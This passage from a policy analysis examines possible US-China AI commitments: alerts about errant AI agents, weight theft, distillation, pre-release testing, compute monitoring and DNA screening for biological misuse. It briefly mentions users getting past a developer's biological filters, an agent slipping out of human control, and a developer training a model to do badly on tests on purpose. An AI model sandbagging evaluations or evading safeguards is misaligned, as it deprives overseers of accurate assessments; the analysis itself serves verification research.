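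Beijing might not believe the message, because "our AI did it by accident" would also be a convenient excuse for spying. Listing the stolen passwords and hidden entry points would make the message more believable, since a real attacker would not give the victim the means to lock him out. The other side should trust an alert more when it does more to hinder the sender's own spies.

If the agent were Chinese, officials would have to admit that AI had not stayed under human control, soon after Xi had insisted that it should. Junior officials would take a serious personal risk by sending that message without permission from above. If China were the victim, a detailed reply from Beijing would reveal to the Americans how much Chinese defenders had noticed and how badly the power company had suffered.

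Military hotlines have a poor record of getting quick responses, as the Hainan collision and the declined call about the balloon showed. But a Chinese general did take Mark Milley's calls, which offered reassurance. An alert admitting an accident is more like Milley's calls, while a victim's request for an explanation is more like the call about the balloon. The channel will therefore probably work better when the government responsible for the accident speaks first.

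Unlike a telephone call, an alert can also be useful even if nobody replies. Washington and Moscow have exchanged written notices about missile tests and similar events since 1988 through centres staffed around the clock. A written AI channel would require each side to receive and pass on messages, which is easier to promise than a conversation between ministers. Regular test messages would check whether each side was doing this, and might help build what Kelly and colleagues call "a habit of talking".

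It would be much harder to tell whether a government had sent every warning it owed. The victim would have to trace the incident, then show that the other government had known about it in time to send a warning. A government that expected to escape blame would have good reason to stay silent, so most alerts will probably concern incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway. These alerts could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

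### Is nuclear launch a special case?

People who see Lima as a first step can point out that two years later, in Shenzhen, the two governments apparently extended the same principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations. On this view, the governments should start with promises that require little of them, learn how the other side uses words such as "control", and then move on to harder subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly prefer gradual confidence-building, although they are discussing AI more generally.

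The case for treating nuclear launch as special is stronger so far. Neither government gives up anything useful by keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but both would lose a military advantage by limiting autonomous drones. Keeping a promise on launch is therefore little evidence that they would keep one on drones. The promises have also taken weaker forms as the subjects have become harder. Both presidents affirmed the Lima statement, but only American officials have described a military agreement in Shenzhen. If Lima had been a first step, the two armed forces would probably have spent the next two years defining its terms, but there is no public sign that they did.

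The view that the military AI commitment is a first step would be more convincing if both governments published the same sentence about military operations, and more so if their defence ministries agreed on what "involved" means. The presidents could publish it at the G20 summit in Miami, since they have supposedly already agreed on the substance.

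## Commitments on model weights: theft, copying and release

A promise about model weights would mostly bind companies, unlike the military promises, which would bind two armed forces. It could take four forms. Washington and Beijing could agree not to steal each other's unpublished weights. They could agree to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. They could require developers to test dangerous models before publishing the weights. Or they could try to keep such models from non-state actors, which is what Scott Bessent described after the Beijing summit in May 2026.

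Neither government has published a text for any of these. The table suggests wordings specific enough to turn out false.

| Promise | Possible wording | What a breach would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | Neither government will copy the unpublished weights of the other country's companies | Perhaps one unusual upload in the victim's logs |
| No distillation | No developer will train on the outputs of the other country's models without permission | Accounts, payments and millions of queries |
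| Testing before release | No developer will publish weights that score above an agreed limit on an agreed test | The weights themselves, which anyone can download |
| Non-state actors | No developer will knowingly give a criminal or terrorist group access to a listed model | Customer records, or nothing if the group downloaded the model |

### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model means copying a file. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which a thief with a 100-megabit connection could copy in about 22 hours. The owner still has the original and won't notice anything missing, so the best chance to catch the thief is while the data is leaving. If the developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same copy would take about three months, giving its security staff much longer to notice.

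An employee may be able to get around such limits. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not find out until December 2023. Ding took designs rather than weights, but the case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed at a company with good security.

The chance of discovering a theft depends on what the thief does with the copy. If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen model, the American developer could probably recognise it. Developers can train a model to give a strange answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any rival model they suspect is a copy. But if an intelligence agency ran the copy only on its own computers, outsiders could not run this test.

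There is no public sign that China has stolen the weights of a frontier American model. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because the public probably wouldn't know about a successful one.

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking would cover weights that Chinese officers stole for Alibaba but not the same weights stolen for the army, and investigators would struggle to tell which had happened. A better clause would forbid copying for any purpose. American intelligence agencies might object, because it would also stop them from taking unpublished Chinese models. Otherwise the United States would give up little, since Chinese developers publish almost all their weights. China would give up the chance to catch up with American developers through a single theft that might never be detected, so it seems unlikely to keep this promise.

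### Copying through the front door

A distiller opens accounts with an American developer instead of breaking into its systems. It asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The most useful answers include step-by-step reasoning, because they show the method as well as the result. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a rival does it because their terms of use forbid it. Anthropic also doesn't sell access in China.

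OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, and the accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, and Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) gives the letter's figures. Anthropic called Alibaba's distillation campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

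| Accusation | Accused company | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, April to June |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | All four, plus StepFun and Z.AI | Millions of exchanges since late 2024, with several American developers |

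The Alibaba figures work out at about 1,160 exchanges per account, or perhaps 15 to 20 a day. Many programmers have more exchanges than that, so a developer can't find distillers by examining accounts one at a time. It has to notice that hundreds of accounts share payment methods, send requests at the same times and submit variations of the same question.

Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Much of the copying goes through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

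Distillation is therefore far easier to observe than theft, but the evidence comes from private companies whose logs outsiders can't check. Anthropic also had a policy to promote, and used the February accusations to argue for the chip controls it has long supported.

The government advisory makes an obvious mistake when it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was on sale until the second half of that year. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. Even so, the mistake makes it easier for Beijing to dismiss the rest of the advisory.

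The agencies say the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered or paid for it. McGuire treats distillation as part of Beijing's own campaign to steal American technology. A promise modelled on the 2015 text, which forbade governments to "knowingly support" theft, would allow the same dispute over Beijing's role.

China answered the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the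 state-run *Global Times*. The two replies are in tension, because the first suggests that Chinese companies didn't need to copy and the second suggests that copying is normal.

The Commerce Ministry had also said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. They probably do, but DeepSeek, for one, published R1 under a licence that allows distillation. American developers have a weaker case when they complain about the use of other people's work without permission. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

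To keep a promise against distillation, Beijing would have to control a handful of laboratories, which is feasible. It would also have to control the resellers, who, like the brokers in the fentanyl trade, can easily reopen under another name. Washington may not press very hard. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

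### Testing before release

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it. This makes a promise about release the easiest of the four to check, and neither government would need access to the other's laboratories.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Outsiders can rerun the test to confirm the 81 percent, but they have to take Moonshot's word for the 90.5 percent, since it presumably never released the unfiltered version.

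A promise would have to set a maximum score as well as a test. A maximum of 85 percent would have allowed Moonshot to publish the model only with the filtering, and a maximum of 50 percent would have ruled out publication even then. The test would also have to cover changes made after download. A criminal can train a filtered model on the missing material, so testers should do the same for a few days and record how far the score rises.

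The great weakness of this promise is that a developer can't recall weights once it has released them, because it can't delete other people's copies. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so it had twelve days in which it could still have decided against releasing them. The two governments could require a longer gap, say 30 days, for models above a certain level, and each could check the dates from public announcements. Testers could also publish a hash of the weights they examined, so that anyone could confirm that the developer released the same file.

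Neither government's testing bodies yet have the authority to run such a system. A June 2026 US executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but Asia Society notes that participation is voluntary and that the test will be classified. A Chinese developer can hardly promise to keep its models below a classified limit.

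Voluntary testing can fail even between allies. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Bessent's plan for the Shenzhen dialogue is to exchange testing methods, which would help both countries write better tests but would not require any developer to submit its models for testing.

### Who would pay for limits on open release

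Open-weight models now follow closely behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months according to the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

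If those gaps persist, an American company that withholds a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, delays the spread of similar abilities by about half a year. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but after that, keeping the withheld model safe matters less than what other developers publish.

A capability limit on open release would affect Chinese developers first, because their best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. Chinese developers also depend more on open release. MacCarthy and Schonander say China has used it to embed its models in technology at home and abroad, and that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict it as a disguised attempt to hold Chinese companies back. They recommend keeping open release out of the safety talks, except for joint work on making open models more secure.

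The United States would also lose from a general ban on open release. Its AI plan of July 2025 describes open models as having "geostrategic value", and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off access to Chinese ones. A ban would therefore require both governments to reverse their own policies. Under a limit on a few dangerous skills, they would give up much less. Moonshot has already accepted a small reduction of this kind without any agreement, removing nine points from a hacking score, which makes such a limit more plausible than a ban. However, it might not agree to remove fifty points.

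### Keeping models from non-state actors

Semafor quotes Bessent as saying the aim is to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that is incompatible with open weights, which any nonstate actor can download. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, describes the aim more narrowly, as stopping bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Under that version, developers could keep publishing weaker models, but they would also have to monitor how customers use closed models.

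The distillation cases show how hard that would be. Anthropic was trying to keep Chinese laboratories out, but it says tens of thousands of fake accounts got in, and a gang would need only one. The distillers were detectable because they asked millions of similar questions, whereas a gang planning one attack on a bank might ask a few hundred. Identity checks would stop careless criminals, but probably not those who can buy an account from a reseller.

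With open weights, the developer has no queries to examine. Police might find a model on a seized computer and work out which company made it, but that would not prove a breach if the release was lawful. Bessent also described the promise as only to develop "best practices", so almost nothing could show that either side had broken it.

A firmer version would commit each government to pass rules, which could require developers to secure unpublished weights, check the identity of customers who use advanced hacking tools, and report stolen models. Judging by the older promises, both governments would probably be fairly good at issuing such rules, since that takes one step, but less good at making resellers obey them.

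Some American politicians worry that the talks themselves would help China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that intellectual property theft was likely. Even discussions of security carry some of this risk, because a detailed account of how a laboratory guards its weights would also help a thief. The two sides could reduce the risk by sharing standards and test results but not the layout of particular systems.

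### What chips and data centres reveal about training

Testing before release covers only models intended for release. If a laboratory trained a dangerous model and kept it, or gave it only to its own government, the other side would have to detect the training.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, and the developer wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is:

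10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

With cooling, these chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph buildings, power lines and cooling equipment on that scale, but the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Inspectors inside the building could learn more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could compare a random sample with the developer's declared training. If a laboratory secretly used a tenth of its chips for another run, inspectors who checked 30 chips at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling would miss chips in an undeclared building, so inspectors would also need a good count of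 each country's chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance. Some rely on security features inside chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But some of the necessary devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

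Location checks are closer to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be near a server in Singapore. In late 2025, Nvidia developed optional software for locating its chips. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company that July over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, so China is unlikely to accept a system that only Americans control.

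There is no public sign that American and Chinese inspectors have tried any of these methods on each other's data centres. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is a partial precedent. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) says American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive around June 2025. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until November 2026, about 17 months later, even though the host government was friendly and the inspectors were looking for physical chips. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run in China would have a harder job.

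Monitoring large training runs would also do nothing about distillation, which takes far less computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in use for every token (word fragment) in the data. A model that uses 32 billion weights at a time and trains on ten billion tokens of copied answers would therefore need about 2 × 10²¹ operations, 50,000 times fewer than the large run above. A hundred chips could finish in about 13 hours.

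Either government can already check whether developers are complying with a limit on what they publish, so McGuire's claim that any AI safety agreement with China would be "impossible to verify" is too broad. He is close to right about secret training runs and stolen weights, at least until engineers have built and tested the equipment needed to detect them.

### Penalties already in use

Washington can punish a breach by refusing chip licences, blacklisting companies or restricting access to American models. These penalties deter a company only if they depend on whether it complies. In the earlier formula for deterrence, the penalty F is the difference between how Washington treats a company that cheats and one that complies, so F is zero if Washington refuses chips to both.

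The chip penalty would hurt Moonshot, which expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the November chip rule as a large increase in scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. But the rule applies whether or not a Chinese laboratory distils, so Moonshot could lose its computing even if it stopped copying.

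Whether the US blacklists a Chinese firm has depended more on trade diplomacy than on the firm's conduct. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American interagency panel approved the listings, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November it did blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary, five months after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation, but the stated reason was the risk of chip diversion. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that its treatment depends on the state of the trade talks.

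The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also restricting Chinese access to their models. Developers that have already cut off Chinese customers have little access left to threaten to withdraw. They could offer supervised access as a reward, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo's view that letting Chinese institutions use the latest American models is "politically radioactive". A dishonest customer could also use that access to distill the models.

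Access to chips would be a stronger reward, and the nuclear reactor deal suggests that Washington could get results by withholding it until China acted. But the negotiators have kept chip controls out of the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it that way and reject letting China buy better chips in return for limits on open models. McGuire also wants chips off the agenda. This caution is sensible, but it means American negotiators can't offer what Beijing most wants.

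China can retaliate, so Washington would risk a much larger dispute by punishing even a small breach. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and delays in rare earth licences have already hurt American manufacturers.

Developers can act against distillation without either government. The security agencies advise them to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data becomes less useful. Some honest customers would also get worse answers. If a developer with ten million customers wrongly flagged one account in a thousand, it would mistreat 10,000 customers, and most would never know why. Still, this penalty falls mainly on the companies doing the copying, and it can end as soon as they stop.

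## Commitments on biological misuse of AI

Any limit on what developers publish needs a list of AI capabilities too dangerous to release, and helping to make a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. The fear is that a model could help someone without training obtain or make a pathogen, which until now only a few experts could have done.

The United States and China could make two different promises about biological misuse of AI. They could act together against non-state actors by testing models for biological risk, filtering the models' answers and making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Or each could promise that its own armed forces and laboratories will not use AI to develop biological weapons. The first promise would mostly bind companies, while the second would bind the two governments, which have already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons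 Convention, a treaty that has no inspectors.

### How much current models help

Models do very well on written questions. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent on a test of practical virology that the research group SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. In the summer of 2025 another group, Active Site, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group finished the whole series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible. Teran, a biosecurity researcher, similarly concludes from the early studies that AI does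 not yet help novices much with laboratory work but helps substantially with biology done on a computer. But the models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable.

Developers mainly rely on filters that refuse dangerous requests. As MacCarthy and Schonander note, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive biology questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. It also describes a September report in which Anthropic said people had got past its biological filters and regional restrictions. These users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not say that they meant harm. The case shows that filters get in the way of legitimate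 research and that determined users can still evade them.

Filters are even weaker on open-weight models, because users can remove them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dangerous biological skills but have much less effective safeguards. This is a good reason to put a second barrier outside the model. A design can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material, and most laboratories buy their DNA from a supplier.

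### Who has to screen DNA orders

To screen an order, a supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence. The supplier can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

Until November 2026, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was largely voluntary in the United States. On 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House issued a national policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes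 the policy in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

China had no national screening requirement by late summer 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Its Biosecurity Law requires state agencies to strengthen monitoring of activities that could serve bioterrorism, which officials could read as grounds for a screening rule. So far they have focused on other issues. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports new rules from November, which mainly control who may collect Chinese people's genetic material and send it abroad.

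| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on DNA orders | National policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | No national requirement found |
| Who must obey | Federally funded researchers, and suppliers who want their business | Nobody, though large suppliers such as BGI and GenScript belong to a voluntary screening group |
| Who looks for evasion | The standards agency NIST tests suppliers and software; the FBI and other authorities receive reports of flagged orders | The suppliers themselves |
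| Penalty | Up to five years without federal funding | None for failing to screen, though illegal trade in pathogens is a crime |

The American policy includes several ways to catch evasion. NIST will send trial orders to see whether suppliers notice them. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, so investigators can trace a suspicious purchase years later. New benchtop machines must block any job that approved software has not authorised.

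The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports the concerns of several American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a customer could divide an order among suppliers so that none sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would require screening much more widely, but neither is law.

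### Does the fentanyl record apply?

DNA screening resembles the control of fentanyl ingredients, since private companies sell a lawful product and the authorities depend on a list, but buyers can switch to unlisted products faster than the list is updated. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents over time. Recent updates have helped. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports good results from the tools tested but still urges new approaches.

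On that precedent, Beijing could pass a screening rule within months of promising one and then enforce it unevenly. Small suppliers would be the most likely to escape enforcement. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34 percent. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang 2025) values the world market in 2023 at 7.16 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan, about an eighth of the total. The gap between China's share of suppliers and its share of the market suggests that many Chinese suppliers are small, although the comparison is inexact because Chinese companies also sell abroad.

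The differences from fentanyl are mostly encouraging. Chinese police have to watch thousands of chemical companies, whereas firms with roughly 80 percent of the world's DNA-making capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. Fentanyl has millions of repeat buyers, so a broker can make a living from the trade. Nobody can build a business selling pathogens to terrorists, and a supplier that skips screening saves a little money on each order but gains almost nothing from filling a dangerous one. Fentanyl made from Chinese chemicals mostly kills Americans, but an epidemic that began anywhere would also hurt China.

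But the standard of success is much higher. Stopping 90 percent of fentanyl shipments would probably save many lives, but if screening stops 90 percent of attempts to buy a dangerous sequence, the other 10 percent could still cause a catastrophe. Suppose four suppliers in five screen their orders properly. Someone who approached suppliers at random would need five attempts on average to find one that doesn't, and the first four would be refused. If each supplier reported its refusals to the police, they would have an average of four warnings before the buyer succeeded. Reporting is therefore nearly as important as screening, and the warnings would have to cross borders if the suppliers were in different countries.

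Sharing screening data would be the hardest part. ChinaTalk suggests that each government first publish totals, such as the share of orders its suppliers screen, and deal with its own suspicious customers privately. Even totals could mislead, depending on what they count. If one large company fills 90 percent of a country's orders and screens them all, while nine small ones screen nothing, the government could truthfully report either that 90 percent of orders are screened or that 10 percent of suppliers screen their orders.

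Outsiders would learn more from trial orders than from totals. If one supplier in ten skipped its checks, a tester who placed orders with 22 random suppliers would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that did. The two governments would have to agree on the testers beforehand, because an unannounced order from an American agency would look to Chinese police like the crime the rule was meant to prevent.

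Chinese scholars object to the American version of screening. Wang Leifan, Sun Tao and Zhang Weiwen (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, explain that the earlier American framework used US export-control lists to identify suspicious foreign orders and customers, so a Chinese supplier that adopted the American screening software would be enforcing American export controls, possibly against Chinese customers. They want China to build its own system quickly and to help write international standards. They add that Chinese law is unclear about whether a company needs a security review before sending order data abroad. A short common list of pathogens, without a company blacklist, would meet the main objection with little loss of safety.

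Because suppliers want American customers, Washington could penalize those that don't screen by denying them access to the American market. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on this access could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The Senate bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* supports, would require every company selling to American customers to screen. As with the deadlines for end-use checks, the penalty would fall on a company that could easily comply. It wouldn't affect a supplier that sells only within China. Customers could also buy from suppliers in third countries, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen.

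Experts disagree about whether to seek an agreement. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for an international agreement "disconnected from reality". McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping biological weapons from non-state actors, but he expects China to break any AI safety agreement that constrains it. ChinaTalk argues for parallel steps on screening, since a country that screens its DNA orders is safer whatever its rival does. This argument is persuasive for screening, which costs little and doesn't slow AI development, but less persuasive for filters on open-weight models, because a Chinese developer that adds them could lose customers to a less restricted rival.

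### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It makes no exception for weapons designed with AI, so a separate promise not to use AI for this purpose would add little. China joined in 1984. The convention had 189 members at the end of 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

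The convention has no inspection system. Members exchange annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research, and China says it has filed one every year since 1989. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Even inspectors would struggle to determine the purpose of research, as investigators did with hacking under the 2015 agreement. The convention allows work on pathogens and toxins for protection and other peaceful uses. A laboratory studying a toxin to find an antidote may need the same equipment, and produce some of the same knowledge, as one developing a weapon.

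This distinction is central to American accusations against China. In its 2024 review of arms control compliance, the State Department cited "possible development of toxins for military purposes", according to The Washington Times (2024). The concern was about marine toxins, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as cover. The department's April 2025 review also said nobody had verified that China ended its offensive programme, which the department dates from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. These suspicions are serious, but alleging "possible" development is far weaker than finding that China has a weapon. The two governments met every year from 2017 to 2019 to discuss compliance, but China cancelled the next meeting, according to The Washington Times (2021).

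China says it has always carried out its obligations, and its officials have made accusations of their own. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. Chinese officials have also repeatedly called for an international investigation of Fort Detrick, an American army research centre in Maryland. The United States says the foreign laboratories belong to their host countries and that it helps those countries detect disease and store samples safely. The number of laboratories is not evidence of a weapons programme, since nearly every country has laboratories that handle pathogens.

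China's stronger complaint is that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have established inspections. The United States argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators while exposing American defence and commercial secrets. That September the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, but they would have been very unlikely to accept the same explanation from China.

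China still tells other members that a verification system is the best way to ensure compliance. Beijing risks little by supporting one while others block it. When the World Health Organization sent investigators to Wuhan in 2021 to study the origin of Covid-19, China didn't give them the raw data they wanted on early patients. It might be just as reluctant to cooperate with weapons inspectors.

Donald Trump seemed to reopen the question in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* described the part on AI's role in biological security as one of the speech's "few coherent sections". There has been no public sign of a working system since. A year later, on the day of the Washington summit, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*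 still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons.

AI could help with verification by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for unusual activity. But because illegal laboratories would be very rare, most of the laboratories it flagged could be lawful. Suppose software examines 10,000 laboratories, of which five are illegal, and correctly flags 80 percent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag four illegal laboratories and about 100 lawful ones, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to tell them apart. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes combining remote monitoring with visits and letting countries appeal assessments. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University,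 warns that governments could also use AI to hide violations from such a system.

Public evidence therefore cannot establish whether either government is complying with the convention, and a promise about AI would have the same problem. A military laboratory could run a model on its own computers, without sending any queries to a commercial developer or ordering DNA from outside.

The convention may be more useful against non-state actors. The chapter *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention already obliges its members to adopt DNA screening. If that is right, the United States and China must each require every supplier to screen. But the convention has no court to settle the question, and ChinaTalk advises keeping screening separate from it, because linking the two would bring in old disputes over inspections and cheating.

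### A shared test before release

Developers in both countries could run the same biological test before they release a model, as well as exchanging test methods. They could do this without showing each other their models' weights.

Suppose the American testing centre and a Chinese institute each write 200 questions. The questions would concern general laboratory skills and harmless organisms, because a set about dangerous pathogens would be useful to an attacker and neither government would share it. They would also agree on a list of requests that a safe model should refuse, and publish a hash of the whole test so that nobody could change it unnoticed.

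Each developer would then test its own model at home. It would ask the 400 questions with the filters off, to measure what the model knows, and make the forbidden requests with the filters on, to see what it refuses. Before release it would publish a hash of the weights and a pass or fail for each part of the test. An exact score would be more informative, but criminals could use a high one to choose a model.

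The pass marks would need some margin because, with 400 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50 percent by about five points either way. Testing refusals can take more attempts. If a filter fails on one forbidden request in a hundred, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in a thousand, they need about 3,000.

| What the other country wants to know | Model kept on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
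|---|---|---|
| Did the test stay the same? | Yes, from the hash | Yes, from the hash |
| Does the released model refuse forbidden requests? | Yes, if its testers can get an account | Yes, but users can remove the refusals |
| Did it pass with the filters off? | No, without a trusted witness | Yes, by running the test again |
| Is the released model the one that passed? | No, because outsiders can't hash weights they don't have | Yes, by comparing hashes |
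| Is the developer keeping a more dangerous model back? | No | No |

Washington could therefore check most Chinese models far better than Beijing could check the leading American ones. China would probably object, and with reason. An American developer could reduce the imbalance by inviting a witness from a third country, who would bring the questions on the day of the test, watch the model answer them and leave without a copy. After release, the witness could ask the public version a sample of the questions and check whether its answers were of similar quality. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for the developer to swap in another model.

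A developer could also train its model to do badly on purpose. If the model's weights were open, outsiders could train it further and see whether the missing skill came back suspiciously fast. If the model were closed, they would have to rely on the developer's government, which may want its company to win.

The law is a further obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 US policy on high-risk research generally permits purely computational work but makes an exception when a country of concern is involved, so officials might have to state explicitly that a shared test is allowed.
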